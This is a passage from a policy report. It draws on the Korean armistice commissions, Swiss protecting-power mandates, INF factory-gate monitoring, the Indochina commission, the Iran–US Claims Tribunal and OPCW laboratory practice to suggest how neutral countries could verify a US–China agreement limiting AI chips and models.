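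The Repatriation Commission also had custody of the prisoners, which probably mattered as much as the extra vote. It held them in camps in the demilitarised zone, a location the UN Command had suggested partly because South Korea's government was so hostile to the plan. The Supervisory Commission, by contrast, had to ask the armies for permission to see weapons that stayed in their hands. The Repatriation Commission's arrangement resembles a neutral data centre, whereas the Supervisory Commission's port teams were more like inspectors visiting a laboratory on its owner's terms.

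The task was also easier to finish, because each prisoner had to answer one question and the terms set deadlines. Each side sent people to persuade its men to return, but most of the prisoners still refused. In January 1954 India returned the remaining prisoners to the armies that had held them, and the UN Command released its prisoners as civilians. The Commission dissolved in February.

The Commission could decide by majority, but it could not make the parties accept its account of events. At Washington's request, the UN Secretary-General circulated *The Korean Question* (1954), the United Nations Command's own report on how the Commission had operated. General Assembly members therefore received one account from the neutral body and another from a party to the dispute.

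### The host that never agreed

South Korea's government did not sign the armistice, which it saw as making the division of the country permanent. Under strong American pressure, it agreed to observe the terms in return for a defence treaty and aid. It therefore had foreign inspectors in five of its cities under an agreement it had not signed.

It also had a reasonable complaint about the Polish and Czech delegations, whose officers received copies of the UN Command's documents on its imports, exports, ships and aircraft as part of their normal work. Mohn saw Poles photographing warships in Pusan harbour while their American escorts looked on. In February 1954 the Swiss member reported that the Czechs and Poles were asking for timetables and manifests for all shipments in the South, including cargo unrelated to weapons. Inspectors in the North had no comparable opportunity to spy.

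In August 1954 the South Korean government organised demonstrations against the Commission in all the large cities. Somebody shot at the Czech delegation in Pusan, and a few days later explosives went off at the barracks of the Polish and Czech inspectors in Kunsan. Schoolchildren sent letters of protest to Panmunjom. The armistice required the UN Command to protect the inspectors, which it did by confining them. By 1956 an inspection of a southern harbour could consist of a flight in a helicopter with covered windows. Fritz Real, the head of the Swiss delegation, described how, above the wharf, an American officer opened the door slightly, let the inspectors look down for a while and closed it again.

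The protests returned in August 1955, when South Korea's acting foreign minister told the Commission to leave the country by midnight on the 13th. Crowds clashed with American guards at the inspectors' camps. A reported nine million people in total took part in demonstrations that year, until President Syngman Rhee's government stopped them in December on firm advice from Washington. The government had arranged the demonstrations, so the turnout is weak evidence of what South Koreans thought, but popular feeling against the Poles and Czechs seems to have been real.

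The Swedes and Swiss were also unhappy, and in April 1954 the Swiss government, with Swedish agreement, asked Washington and Beijing whether the Commission could be dissolved. The Americans were in favour, but Zhou Enlai, China's foreign minister, wanted to keep it and called it "an island of contacts in a sea without contacts". Sweden and Switzerland stayed, partly because they thought that leaving would damage their relations with China and the Soviet Union. A compromise in 1955 closed four of the ten inspection sites.

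### The end of the limits

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command suspended the armistice's inspection provisions in the South. It blamed northern violations and obstruction by the Polish and Czech members. The Commission agreed unanimously to withdraw its teams provisionally, and by 12 June they were all back in Panmunjom. The northern side wanted the Commission to keep the right to send the teams out again, but the Commission never did so.

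The limit in paragraph 13(d) lasted a year longer than the inspections. On 21 June 1957 the UN Command announced that, because the North had brought in new types of weapon without reporting them, it would no longer observe the limit until the military balance was restored. In January 1958 the press reported that American nuclear weapons were in South Korea, and within days the army paraded Honest John missiles and atomic artillery near Seoul. Matador missiles arrived in December.

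The northern side wrote to the Commission to protest. The Poles and Czechs wanted the Commission to express concern, but the Swedes and Swiss thought the matter lay outside its mandate. After three meetings the Commission forwarded the letter to the Armistice Commission with a note that it had "considered" the letter.

### Bad neutrals, or limits that nobody wanted?

Obstruction in the North started within weeks of the armistice and did not depend on a vote of the Commission. American officials came to blame the Commission's membership, since half the inspectors worked for one side, and the voting record supports them. But a team of four Swiss officers would have faced the same empty stations. They could have agreed on a report saying so, but it would have told the UN Command nothing new.

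There is also good evidence that the American side wanted to end the limits. In January 1955 the UN commander proposed that Washington dissolve the Commission and cancel both limits, alone if necessary. The Defense Department objected on political and legal grounds, and that spring the administration struggled to prove the violations that would justify cancelling 13(d). An impartial commission might have proved them, so better neutrals could have allowed Washington to end the limits sooner. Kim Bo-Young, a South Korean historian, argues that the UN Command suspended the inspections in 1956 to prepare for bringing in modern weapons.

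South Korea's behaviour after 13(d) lapsed in June 1957 supports the same conclusion. In July its military leaders thanked the Swedish delegate and invited the Swedes and Swiss to dinner, and by 1959 Rhee was praising the two countries' work on the radio. The Commission still had the same four members, but it was no longer an obstacle to rearmament. However, its inspectors had also left the southern ports, so spying was less of a worry.

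The limit itself, paragraph 13(d) of the armistice, was badly designed, and Jonsson concludes that it was doomed to fail. Holding both armies to the types of weapon they had in 1953 could work for a short time, and the negotiators meant the armistice to be temporary, but the peace conference in Geneva failed in 1954. The limit also applied only to imports, so either side could make as many weapons at home as it liked.

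The parties' unwillingness to live with the limits therefore better explains why the limits collapsed. The make-up of the Commission explains a narrower but still important problem, the lack of an agreed record of who broke them first. Each side could tell its allies that the other had cheated, and nobody whom both accepted could contradict the claim.

### How two neutrals stopped being neutral

The Commission continued after its task had ended. Each delegation had about ten members by the end of 1959, and their formal meetings lasted a few minutes. The officers checked the arithmetic in the two sides' reports on troop movements and kept up informal contacts with both, which helped to reduce tension after several serious incidents. Both sides told visitors that the Commission's presence discouraged war. Nobody can test that, but neither side tried to abolish the Commission in those decades.

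The communist governments of Poland and Czechoslovakia fell in 1989. North Korea had accepted the two countries as neutrals because they were on its side, and they no longer were. When Czechoslovakia split at the start of 1993, the Czech Republic offered to take over its seat. The UN Command, China and the other members of the Commission all agreed, but North Korea replied that two new countries had come into existence and that only it could choose a replacement. It proposed Finland or Cuba at one point but never appointed anyone. It interrupted the Czech camp's supplies of food, electricity and water, and the delegation left in April.

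The Polish delegation stayed until 1995, when North Korea told it to leave by 28 February, saying that it would regard any later stay as illegal and could not guarantee the delegates' security. Poland and the remaining members protested that only both sides together could change the armistice, and China refused to let the Polish delegation operate from Beijing. In May 1995 North Korea closed its part of the Commission's premises and barred the neutral officers from crossing the line without special permission.

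Poland never gave up its seat, and its officers now travel through South Korea to attend the Commission's meetings. Sweden and Switzerland each keep about five officers in a camp just south of the line. They watch South Korean and American military exercises, interview North Koreans who arrive in the South, and write reports that North Korea ignores. Their main purpose is to show that the armistice is still in force. Only one side supports their work, so the Commission no longer operates as a neutral body was meant to.

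### Lessons for AI inspectors

An AI agreement could avoid a dispute like the one at Uiju by recording what each side holds at the start, using the cryptographic commitments described in the previous section. If each government had lodged a commitment to its list of aircraft on the day of the armistice, the North could later have proved that particular jets were on its list without revealing how they were built. For AI, the two governments would lodge commitments to their inventories of chips and trained models. Anything a side never declared would still go undetected.

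They would also have to write the limit to cover more than one route. A cap on imported chips would miss chips made in Chinese factories, just as 13(d) missed domestic weapons. Weilenmann noted that the UN Command could keep munitions on a Japanese island about 55 kilometres from Korea, outside the area the limit covered. American companies with data centres abroad could likewise keep chips there.

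Equal rules would again expose one side more than the other, because the United States has far more computing power than China and so more to inspect. American politicians would notice the imbalance, and if China restricted inspectors, Washington would be under pressure to do the same. In Korea, matching the other side's restrictions left both sides with less information than they had agreed to share. The agreement could instead have the attestor publish how many visits it requested and how many each government refused, and treat each refusal as an inspection result.

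This would also make a tied vote less powerful. As Sweden complained at the UN in 1954, a panel needs an odd number of members. But Washington and Beijing would have to agree on who holds the deciding vote, which may be the hardest appointment to make. Automated checks can deadlock too. In Cankaya's audit room, a government could suppress an unwelcome answer by making its own computers disagree with the others. The parties should decide beforehand how long to wait for an answer and what it means if none arrives.

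AI companies may be the closest equivalent to South Korea, because they would have inspectors in their buildings under a treaty they had not signed. They could make inspections impossible while claiming to protect staff or customers. A neutral host, unlike Seoul, could refuse to take part. But if its public later turned against the site, its police could do as the UN Command did and confine the inspectors indoors to protect them. The headquarters agreement should therefore oblige the host to protect the inspections as well as the inspectors.

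The Polish and Czech cases suggest that an AI agreement would also need a list of substitutes approved in advance by both governments, and a rule that a departing country stays until its successor arrives. The armistice named four neutral countries but had no procedure for replacing one, so North Korea could expel a member and leave the seat empty.

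## What do protecting powers show about serving two hostile governments?

The neutral inspectors in Korea answered to both sides at once, so they could deadlock whenever the sides disagreed. By contrast, one government chooses a protecting power to look after its citizens and property in a hostile country and to carry its messages. The hostile government must accept the choice, but the two rivals need not agree on anything else, and nobody votes. Switzerland has done this job for the United States in Tehran since 1980, including in 2026, while American aircraft were bombing Iran.

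### How the job grew

The modern use of protecting powers dates from the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, when every belligerent appointed one. Britain acted for France, Switzerland for Bavaria and Baden, and the United States for the North German Confederation. Elihu Washburne, the American minister in Paris, raised the American flag over the North German embassy, kept its archives safe and arranged for 30,000 North Germans to leave France. He stayed in Paris through the siege and fed 3,000 German civilians who were still there.

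Protecting powers took on new tasks in later wars as governments requested them one by one. In 1898, during its war with Spain, the United States became the first government to ask for neutral inspection of prisoner-of-war camps. In the Boer War, the Boers would not let American diplomats pass British money to prisoners, and the Netherlands, acting for the Boers, could not get the two sides to exchange prisoners' names. A few years later, Russia and Japan did exchange lists, through France and the United States. The Geneva Convention of 1929 made this custom a rule and gave protecting powers the right to inspect camps.

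The practice peaked in the Second World War. By 1943/44 Switzerland held 219 mandates for 35 states, according to Swissinfo, the international service of Swiss public broadcasting. *How Switzerland protected Latin American interests in Nazi Europe* (Pereira, 2025) gives more than 200 mandates for about 42 countries. Switzerland represented another eight states unofficially, which probably explains the higher country count. About 40% of the mandates came from Latin America, where governments had broken with Germany, Italy and Japan under American pressure.

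Switzerland took on more mandates partly because the United States, the most popular protecting power, had dropped out. The United States held 54 mandates during the First World War and 75 at the start of the Second, and had to hand them over each time it joined the fighting. Few governments saw it as disinterested during the Cold War, and it has obtained only one mandate since 1945.

Swiss conduct in the war was not strictly neutral either. Stella Krepp, a historian interviewed by Pereira, does not think Switzerland can claim to have stayed neutral, because it had close economic relations with Germany, especially in gold. The Allies objected to this trade but still left their mandates with the Swiss, because they needed a representative whom Germany would admit. A country with no German ties might have been less useful to them.

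### Three consents, and how a mandate ends

Two treaties govern the work of protecting powers today. Swiss Review, a magazine for Swiss citizens abroad, distinguishes a "Geneva mandate" from a "Vienna mandate". Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, a protecting power monitors how a country at war treats enemy prisoners, wounded soldiers and civilians. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, a protecting power represents a government that has broken off relations with another, whether or not the two are at war. Nearly all recent mandates are Vienna mandates.

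Either kind of protecting power needs the consent of three states. Under the definition in *Protecting powers*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, one party to the conflict designates the state, the enemy accepts it, and the state itself agrees to serve. The two rivals may choose the same country or different ones. According to the Swiss government's list of its mandates, Switzerland represents Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia, and since June 2024 it has done the same for Mexico and Ecuador. Spain, Sweden and Switzerland together represented Japan in the United States during the Second World War.

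A protecting power can have its own diplomats do the work, or it can lend its status to diplomats from the country it represents. Britain pioneered the second method after 1965, when nine African countries broke off relations with it over Rhodesia. British diplomats stayed in some of their old embassies as "interests sections", which were formally part of the protecting powers' embassies and covered by their immunity.

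Either rival or the protecting power can end the arrangement. Algeria represented Iran in Washington until January 1992, when Iranian leaders expressed support for an Algerian Islamist party and Algeria refused to continue. Pakistan took over in March. In November 1945, Switzerland told the Latin American governments that its offices in Germany were closing and that they should ask the Americans instead. The arrangement also ends when the rivals restore relations, as the United States and Cuba did in 2015.

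### Visiting the camps

Visits to prisoner-of-war camps come closest to verification. Article 126 of the 1949 *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* lets a protecting power's delegates go anywhere prisoners may be, including workplaces and the stations they pass through during transfers. Unlike the Swiss officers at the empty railway stations of North Korea, these delegates can choose the sites, interview prisoners without witnesses, and visit as often and for as long as they want. The detaining country may refuse a visit only for imperative military necessity, and only as an exceptional and temporary measure.

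During the Second World War, under the weaker 1929 rules, a Swiss visit to a German camp exposed the killing of prisoners. In March 1944, 76 Allied airmen tunnelled out of Stalag Luft III, in what is now Poland. The Germans recaptured 73 of them, and the Gestapo shot 50. The British government learned of the deaths through the Swiss visit, and on 19 May Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, announced them to the House of Commons. Germany maintained that the men had resisted arrest or tried to escape again, but in June Eden called the killings murder.

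The Swiss reported that the men were dead and left Britain to make the accusation. This division of labour was deliberate. In 1929 governments had rejected the Red Cross's proposal that it be responsible for making sure states complied with the treaty, and the 1949 convention kept the same approach. A protecting power may offer its good offices when the parties disagree about what the rules mean, but under Article 132 the parties decide between themselves how to investigate an alleged violation.

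Delegates also do not publicize their findings. A protecting power reports to the government whose prisoners it has visited, and that government decides what to make public. The Red Cross, which works for neither side, is more discreet. It raises problems privately with the authorities holding the prisoners, and it considers speaking out only when violations are major and either repeated or likely to be repeated, private approaches have failed, and publicity would help the victims. If a government publishes extracts from a Red Cross report, the Red Cross reserves the right to publish the whole report.

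The Red Cross's discretion makes jailers more willing to admit it, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell from its silence whether it is satisfied or still complaining in private. Prisoners' relatives may accept that because they want conditions to improve, but a government that has limited its own AI development on condition that a rival does the same could not, because it needs to know whether the rival is complying. For AI, the protecting power's practice of reporting to the government that appointed it is the better model.

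Reciprocity also supported the visits, and AI inspectors would want it too. Germany and the Western Allies each held the other's prisoners, so each could retaliate. Where reciprocity was missing, or where a prisoner's government had collapsed, the system protected few people. About 70% of prisoners in the Second World War lost their protecting power because their government had ceased to exist or its enemy disputed its legitimacy.

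### Why governments stopped appointing them

The drafters of 1949 responded by making the appointment of a protecting power compulsory, but states at war have almost never appointed one since. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Protecting Powers* overstates this by claiming that no state has accepted the role in any conflict since 1949. Protecting powers covered British and French interests, though not Israel's, in the Suez crisis of 1956, and one already in place continued to work when India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961. Longer lists, which usually stop at about five cases, add the 1971 war between India and Pakistan and the 1982 Falklands war, and all of these wars were short.

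Many of the worst wars after 1945 were between governments that each claimed to be the only legitimate one, as in Korea and Vietnam. Such governments refused to have relations with any country that recognised the other side, which left almost no country that could represent both. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions offered a way round this. The Red Cross asks each side for a list of at least five states it would accept, then approaches any country on both lists, so the enemies never have to speak to each other.

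The procedure has not revived the protecting power system, and the Red Cross has become the accepted substitute. It now has a right under customary law to visit people detained in an international war, according to the *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention* (2021).

The history of protecting powers since 1949 suggests that governments should choose inspectors before they need them. Once fighting starts, each government can find a reason to reject every candidate, and a duty to appoint somebody is hard to enforce. An AI agreement should therefore name the inspecting countries in its text and take effect only after they have accepted.

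### Between Washington and Tehran

The United States broke off relations with Iran in April 1980, five months after students had taken the staff of its Tehran embassy hostage. Switzerland has been its protecting power there since 21 May 1980, according to *Representations* (2026), a notice from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. Swiss staff in Tehran process American passport applications and help Americans in trouble. In Washington, by contrast, Iran's own employees run an interests section within the Pakistani embassy. Its director is the section's only Iranian diplomat, as the two governments agreed in 1981.

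Carrying messages is the more valuable service. In January 2020, hours after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Washington used the Swiss channel to urge Iran not to escalate. The protecting power has to do little more than relay messages accurately and keep them secret, and neither government has to admit that it is talking to the other.

The war that began on 28 February 2026 was a harder test. *U.S.-Iran diplomatic channel remains open, Switzerland says* (Farge, 2026) reported two days later that the channel was still active and working in both directions. Four Swiss employees left Iran on 3 March. The ambassador and the last five left by road on 11 March because the Swiss foreign ministry could no longer guarantee their safety. Announcing the embassy's closure, FDFA (2026) said that Switzerland could exercise its mandate from anywhere, and that it would keep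 passing messages and inform Americans in Iran through a website.

Four Swiss employees returned to the embassy in Tehran in late April 2026, after Switzerland consulted both Iran and the United States. The channel between the two governments had stayed open throughout, according to the Swiss government's *Swiss embassy in Tehran to gradually reopen* (2026), but the embassy could not yet offer consular services. The previous summer's war had also closed the embassy, from 20 June to 6 July 2025.

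The evidence that the channel worked comes from the Swiss foreign ministry, which gave no details of the traffic. The channel could have been open without carrying anything important. The closures show that some parts of the job depend on location more than others. Swiss officials could relay a message from Bern but could not visit anybody in Tehran. AI inspectors would similarly probably have to leave a data centre during a crisis, when their reports mattered most. Recording devices like the network taps that Cankaya proposes could keep running without them, but only if the Prover left the devices alone and the readings could still get out.

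The work also makes a small country's diplomats worth spying on. In July 2025 The Jerusalem Post reported a warning from the Swiss intelligence service that the American mandate "increases the visibility of Swiss personnel to hostile services". The service said Iran, Russia, China and North Korea had stepped up intelligence activity against Switzerland. People who carried the results of AI inspections would attract at least as much attention.

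### The talks at Bürgenstock

Switzerland did not become the mediator in 2026, despite its 46 years as a protecting power in Tehran. Pakistan arranged the ceasefire in April and hosted the first talks in Islamabad. Pakistan and Qatar were the key actors in reaching the memorandum of understanding that followed, according to La Télé's *Accord Iran-États-Unis : Cassis dit que la Suisse peut aider* (2026). Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister, saw a role for Switzerland in the detailed discussions afterwards.

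Dawn's *Switzerland offers to host signing of US-Iran peace deal* (2026) reported that Switzerland offered on 12 June to host the signing if the parties wanted it. They settled on Bürgenstock, a mountain resort in central Switzerland. On 17 June the Swiss government approved an army deployment and a temporary closure of the airspace for a ceremony two days later. The two presidents signed remotely that day instead, Donald Trump at Versailles and Masoud Pezeshkian in Tehran. The parties then postponed the follow-up talks planned for the 19th.

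FDFA's *Memorandum of Understanding between the USA and Iran* (2026) is a running log of the talks, which began on 21 June. Vice-President J.D. Vance led the American delegation, and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, led the Iranian one. The Swiss called themselves the facilitator and Pakistan and Qatar the mediators. The day before the talks began, the FDFA said that for reasons of confidentiality it could not disclose more about who was present or what they were discussing. After a night of negotiation, the parties had agreed to set up a high-level committee and had a roadmap for a final agreement within 60 days. They also set up a channel to keep the Strait of Hormuz open and end the fighting in Lebanon, according to The Jordan Times' *After Iran-US talks, Swiss eye 'immediate resumption' of technical discussions*.

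A second round of talks followed at the resort on 28 June. On 8 July, 16 days into the roadmap, the ceasefire broke down after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. The Swiss venue was hardly to blame, but having a good venue did not prevent the breakdown. On 3 August the Swiss foreign ministry told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that it was still in contact with both governments about possible talks.

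Cassis credited the decades of work in Tehran with building the trust that brought the delegations to Switzerland. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, and it is only partly convincing. Pakistan has represented Iran in Washington since 1992, so it had a comparable record. It also shares a 900-kilometre border with Iran, has close ties with Saudi Arabia and had its own reasons to want the war over. Two bridging states brokered the deal, while legally neutral Switzerland provided a secure hotel. An AI agreement might well divide the work in the same way, with different countries hosting the talks, drafting a compromise and carrying out inspections.

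### Russia's refusal

In August 2022, the Russian foreign ministry announced that it had refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, a role the Swiss had played for other countries for 150 years. Ukraine had cut diplomatic relations with Russia on the first day of the invasion and wanted Switzerland to represent it, and the Swiss had agreed. The ministry said Switzerland was no longer neutral because it had adopted the European Union's sanctions.

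But Russia did not reject Switzerland for everything. The Swiss government's 2024 list still included its mandates for Russia in Georgia and for Georgia in Russia, both dating from 2009. Russian negotiators also went to Geneva in February 2026 for talks with Ukraine and the United States. Russia may have objected to any new favour for a country that had joined the sanctions, or it may have looked at who would benefit. The mandate in Georgia serves Russian citizens, whereas the one it rejected for Ukraine would have served Ukrainians. Both explanations fit the record, but the second is more worrying for a prospective host, because it suggests that good conduct by Switzerland would not have been enough to win Russia's consent.

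Ukrainian prisoners could not rely on the substitute either. In July 2022 an explosion killed about 50 of them at Olenivka, a prison in Russian-occupied Ukraine. The Red Cross asked for access to the site and the wounded and did not get it, even though Article 126 was in force.

### What an attestor could borrow

The United States and China have embassies in each other's capitals, so they do not need protecting powers for ordinary diplomacy, but they could copy the way hostile governments appoint them. Washington would choose a country to inspect Chinese data centres from among those Beijing was willing to admit, and Beijing would choose one to inspect American data centres in the same way. The Red Cross's method of comparing lists could help them find countries acceptable to both. Each government would receive reports from an inspector it had picked itself, and there could be no two-two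 votes like those in Korea.

The drawback is that the two governments would have no common record. If Washington's inspector reported that a developer in Hangzhou had broken the limit, Beijing could dismiss the report as the word of an American agent, much as Germany disputed how the airmen had died. An agreement that relied on such reports would have to work as a private assurance to each government, and would be less useful for persuading allies or the public that the other side had cheated.

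Some of the rights in Article 126 would transfer well to AI verification. Interviewing engineers without their managers present would need no new technology and might reveal more than log files. The right to choose any site would be harder to obtain, because a prisoner-of-war camp seldom holds military secrets, while a data centre might hold a country's best model and its intelligence agency's work. Inspectors would also need much more skill to find a problem with a chip than to learn from prisoners what is wrong in a camp.

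Protecting powers are not a precedent for a host that would rule on whether a government had kept its word. The questions Amodo proposes for attestors, such as whether a group of chips is training a model or only running one, are similar to ones a Swiss delegate could have answered in 1944. Whether a developer's safety tests were good enough is a judgement, and states have not let protecting powers make such judgements about them. Article 132 tells the parties to agree on an umpire if they cannot agree on how to investigate, but no enquiry under it has been completed. The two governments would do better to write their limits as numbers wherever they can, and to choose an umpire for the remaining disputes before any arise.

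## How often do rival powers let third countries check their agreements?

Two rival governments with an arms control treaty usually inspect each other and seldom ask a third country to do it. This is a serious objection to using a neutral host. The United States and the Soviet Union had at least as much reason to fear each other's spies as the United States and China have now, and they still let each other's inspectors in.

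*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) provides the best figures, using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It distinguishes inspectors sent by the other party, those from an organisation that the treaty created, and those borrowed from an existing organisation. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties among many states, organisations supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Leklem and Maheshwari think the reason is largely practical, because two governments can arrange visits to each other but a hundred cannot easily. They also think governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

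*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) reports from the same data that 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms relied on the parties' own inspectors. Even in multilateral treaties, 53% did.

Mutual inspection has also tended to be strict. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how much inspectors could see and whether inspections started automatically. Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow took the top three places, with scores between 53 and 59, while the worldwide Biological Weapons Convention scored under 19. Miars and colleagues chose how much weight to give each feature, so small differences in score mean little. They attribute the nuclear treaties' high scores to the superpowers' equal incentive to demand rigorous checks and equal ability to insist on them. Outside inspectors can be strict too.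 The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had the fourth-highest score, about 49.

### What the 95% leaves out

Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre collected arms control agreements going back to 1817 for its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, a database it released in June 2024 and expanded a year later. One table lists the mechanisms for verifying compliance, including who inspects and what they may see. All three teams analysed the database at a two-day research event in April 2026, so their findings are preliminary. They disagree on the number of treaties, as Chennery and colleagues attribute the same 99 mechanisms to 31 agreements.

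A treaty with ten kinds of inspection counts ten times in these figures. A few decisions by Washington and Moscow may therefore account for much of the 95%, which makes it weaker evidence about other pairs of rivals.

None of the three categories covers third countries acting as inspectors, so the figures do not measure how well one would do the job. The period also starts too late to include the Korean commission and its successor in Indochina, and a tribunal that settles money claims is not a form of arms control.

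The database covers only agreements that governments reached, and this limitation matters most when assessing neutral hosts. If two rivals gave up on a deal because neither would admit the other's inspectors, the failure would not appear among the 99 mechanisms. In the early 1960s, for example, American, British and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests required, and in 1963 they settled for a partial ban with no inspections. Neutral inspectors might have helped, or Moscow might have refused them too.

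### Two factory gates

The best-known case of mutual inspection began in July 1988 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors beside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah.

The inspectors could not enter either plant. They watched the gates day and night and patrolled the fence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from an official American history. Votkinsk still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20 and whose second stage differed in length by 20 centimetres. The Americans could therefore weigh, measure and scan any railway wagon big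 enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a missile's canister opened and look inside.

For the sake of reciprocity, Washington offered the Soviets the plant at Magna, Utah, to inspect, although the rocket motors made there had gone out of production in 1987. They used a tape measure and a measuring rod. Reciprocity also affected how the inspectors lived. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, so the American commanders would fly to Magna to check. A neutral inspector would have no such leverage, because a neutral country has no missile plant for the inspected side to visit.

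Third countries had small roles under the INF Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union took their disputes to a joint commission that met in Geneva, but Switzerland had no vote on it. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that countries where the superpowers kept missiles had to consent to inspections there. Nobody outside the two governments could rule on a violation, and this became a problem long after the resident inspectors had left. The United States complained from at least 2013 that Russia was breaking the treaty and withdrew in 2019, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

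Like the inspectors at Votkinsk, the network taps in Cankaya's plan monitor what crosses a site's boundary, not what happens inside. The INF experience suggests that Washington and Beijing could check an AI agreement without a third country if it limited something as measurable as a missile's length, such as the number of chips used for training.

### Indochina gets a casting vote

A year after the Korean armistice, the negotiators who ended France's war in Indochina tried neutral supervision again. The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954) created an International Commission for Supervision and Control, chaired by non-aligned India, with Canada, a Western ally, and Poland, a Soviet ally, as the other members. Similar commissions operated in Laos and Cambodia.

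The rules avoided several of the Korean mistakes. The Commission had an odd number of members and normally decided by majority, with the chairman's vote decisive if the members split. It could start an investigation on its own initiative or when one party asked. Its mobile teams could move freely along Vietnam's frontiers and the dividing line, and local authorities had to give them documents and summon witnesses. Elsewhere in the country, the teams needed the agreement of the army in control.

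Each member still had a veto on the gravest questions. Article 42 required the Commission to be unanimous on violations that might restart the war, such as an army's refusal to withdraw or an attack across the line. If the members disagreed, the Commission had to send a majority report and one or more minority reports to the governments that had attended the Geneva Conference, so a veto could not suppress the evidence. An AI agreement could adopt this rule, which would require an inspector who blocked a finding to explain the objection in writing.

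The Commission used its powers in June 1962, eight years after the ceasefire. India and Canada found that North Vietnam was sending men and arms to fight in the South, and that South Vietnam had accepted forbidden American military aid and in effect formed an alliance with the United States. The US Office of the Historian's *208. Editorial Note* records that Poland dissented and India published a rebuttal. In April, the Commission had protested to both Vietnamese governments that they were not cooperating with its inspections for war material.

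A majority found against both sides, which is close to what a neutral body should do. India's deciding vote produced a record, which Korea never had. The State Department republished the report within a month, even though it criticised an American ally, presumably because the case against Hanoi was useful. But neither side changed its conduct, and the war went on. The Geneva powers had no agreed penalty to impose, and some of them were arming the two sides.

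When the United States and North Vietnam made peace in 1973, the new monitoring commission again had four members. Two were communist, Hungary and Poland, and two were anti-communist, Canada and Indonesia, according to a Clemson University bibliography. Canada left after a few months and Iran replaced it.

### A tribunal with money behind it

Outsiders had much more success deciding claims between Iran and the United States in The Hague. In January 1981 Algeria brokered the end of the hostage crisis and recorded each government's commitments in two declarations. These set up the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which heard claims by American citizens and companies against Iran, Iranian claims against the United States, and disputes between the two governments.

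Each government appoints three of the Tribunal's nine members, and those six choose three more from third countries. If they cannot agree, an outside official called the Appointing Authority chooses, so neither government can stop the Tribunal by refusing every candidate, as North Korea did with the Czech seat. Cases go to the full Tribunal or to one of three chambers, each chaired by a third-country member who can break a tie between the Iranian and American members.

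In January 1982 Iran tried to remove a chairman, the Swedish judge Nils Mangård, by claiming the right to disqualify him on its own authority (*Re Judge N. Mangård*, 1985). Mangård kept the seat. In September 1984 an Iranian arbitrator physically attacked a Swedish judge of the Tribunal. Much later, Iran used the agreed procedure to challenge two third-country arbitrators, one of them the Tribunal's president. Its notice, which opens the excerpt from Caplan in *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports*, asked the Appointing Authority to decide.

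By 1990, all nine people who had filled the tribunal's third-country seats came from Western Europe, and critics suspected a Western bias. Caron (1990) replied in *The Nature of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* that Iran or its arbitrators had agreed to seven of the nine. This is an encouraging precedent for an AI attestor, because Iran accepted individuals from countries it was unlikely to consider neutral.

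The awards were also easy to collect. Iran placed part of its unfrozen assets in a security account of up to $1 billion, which could be used only to pay claims against it. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, according to the terms on Overheid.nl (1981), the Dutch government's legal website. The Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981), records that both governments chose the Dutch central bank to manage the bank that held the money. Private American claimants won more than $2.5 billion, by the U.S. State Department's count. Iran stopped topping up the account in November 1992, more than a decade after the arrangement began.

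The account served the purpose that Harack and colleagues intend for chips stored on neutral ground. It was also easier to protect than chips would be, because money held in Amsterdam reveals nothing about the country that deposited it. Four outside parties shared the work: Algeria mediated, the Netherlands hosted, the Dutch central bank looked after the money, and individual arbitrators decided the cases.

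Promises of restraint have gone much less well. In 1981 the United States pledged not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. Iran complained to the Tribunal in 1996 that American sanctions and covert operations broke this pledge, and that case is still pending. The United States argues that the pledge was a general political commitment that created no legal obligation. Doughty Street Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, reports in *Case A-34* that Iran has now filed another case under the same clause, over American military operations since early 2025, and expects that case to wait for years.

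A limit on AI is also a promise of restraint. The two governments would need to express the limit as a number, set a deadline for any ruling, and state that the limit is binding, so that neither could later call it only a statement of policy.

### Samples without names

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the worldwide ban on chemical weapons from The Hague, spreads both secret information and political pressure among laboratories in different countries. Its inspectors take samples to the OPCW's own laboratory at Rijswijk, where staff split them and send the parts to member countries' laboratories that have passed regular proficiency tests. Diplomat Magazine (2018) reported this procedure for samples from Douma in Syria, where inspectors were investigating an alleged chemical attack.

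The OPCW also sends the laboratories control samples that it has prepared itself. If a laboratory misses the chemical in a control, or finds one in a blank, its other results are unreliable. The OPCW keeps secret which laboratories it uses and doesn't give member governments the laboratories' full reports.

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for help. Four laboratories analysed the samples, two for the patients' exposure and two for traces in the surroundings. *Novichok between opinion and fact* (Arms Control Law, 2018) reports that all four confirmed the toxic chemical and that the results matched Britain's identification. The laboratories left the question of who had used it to others.

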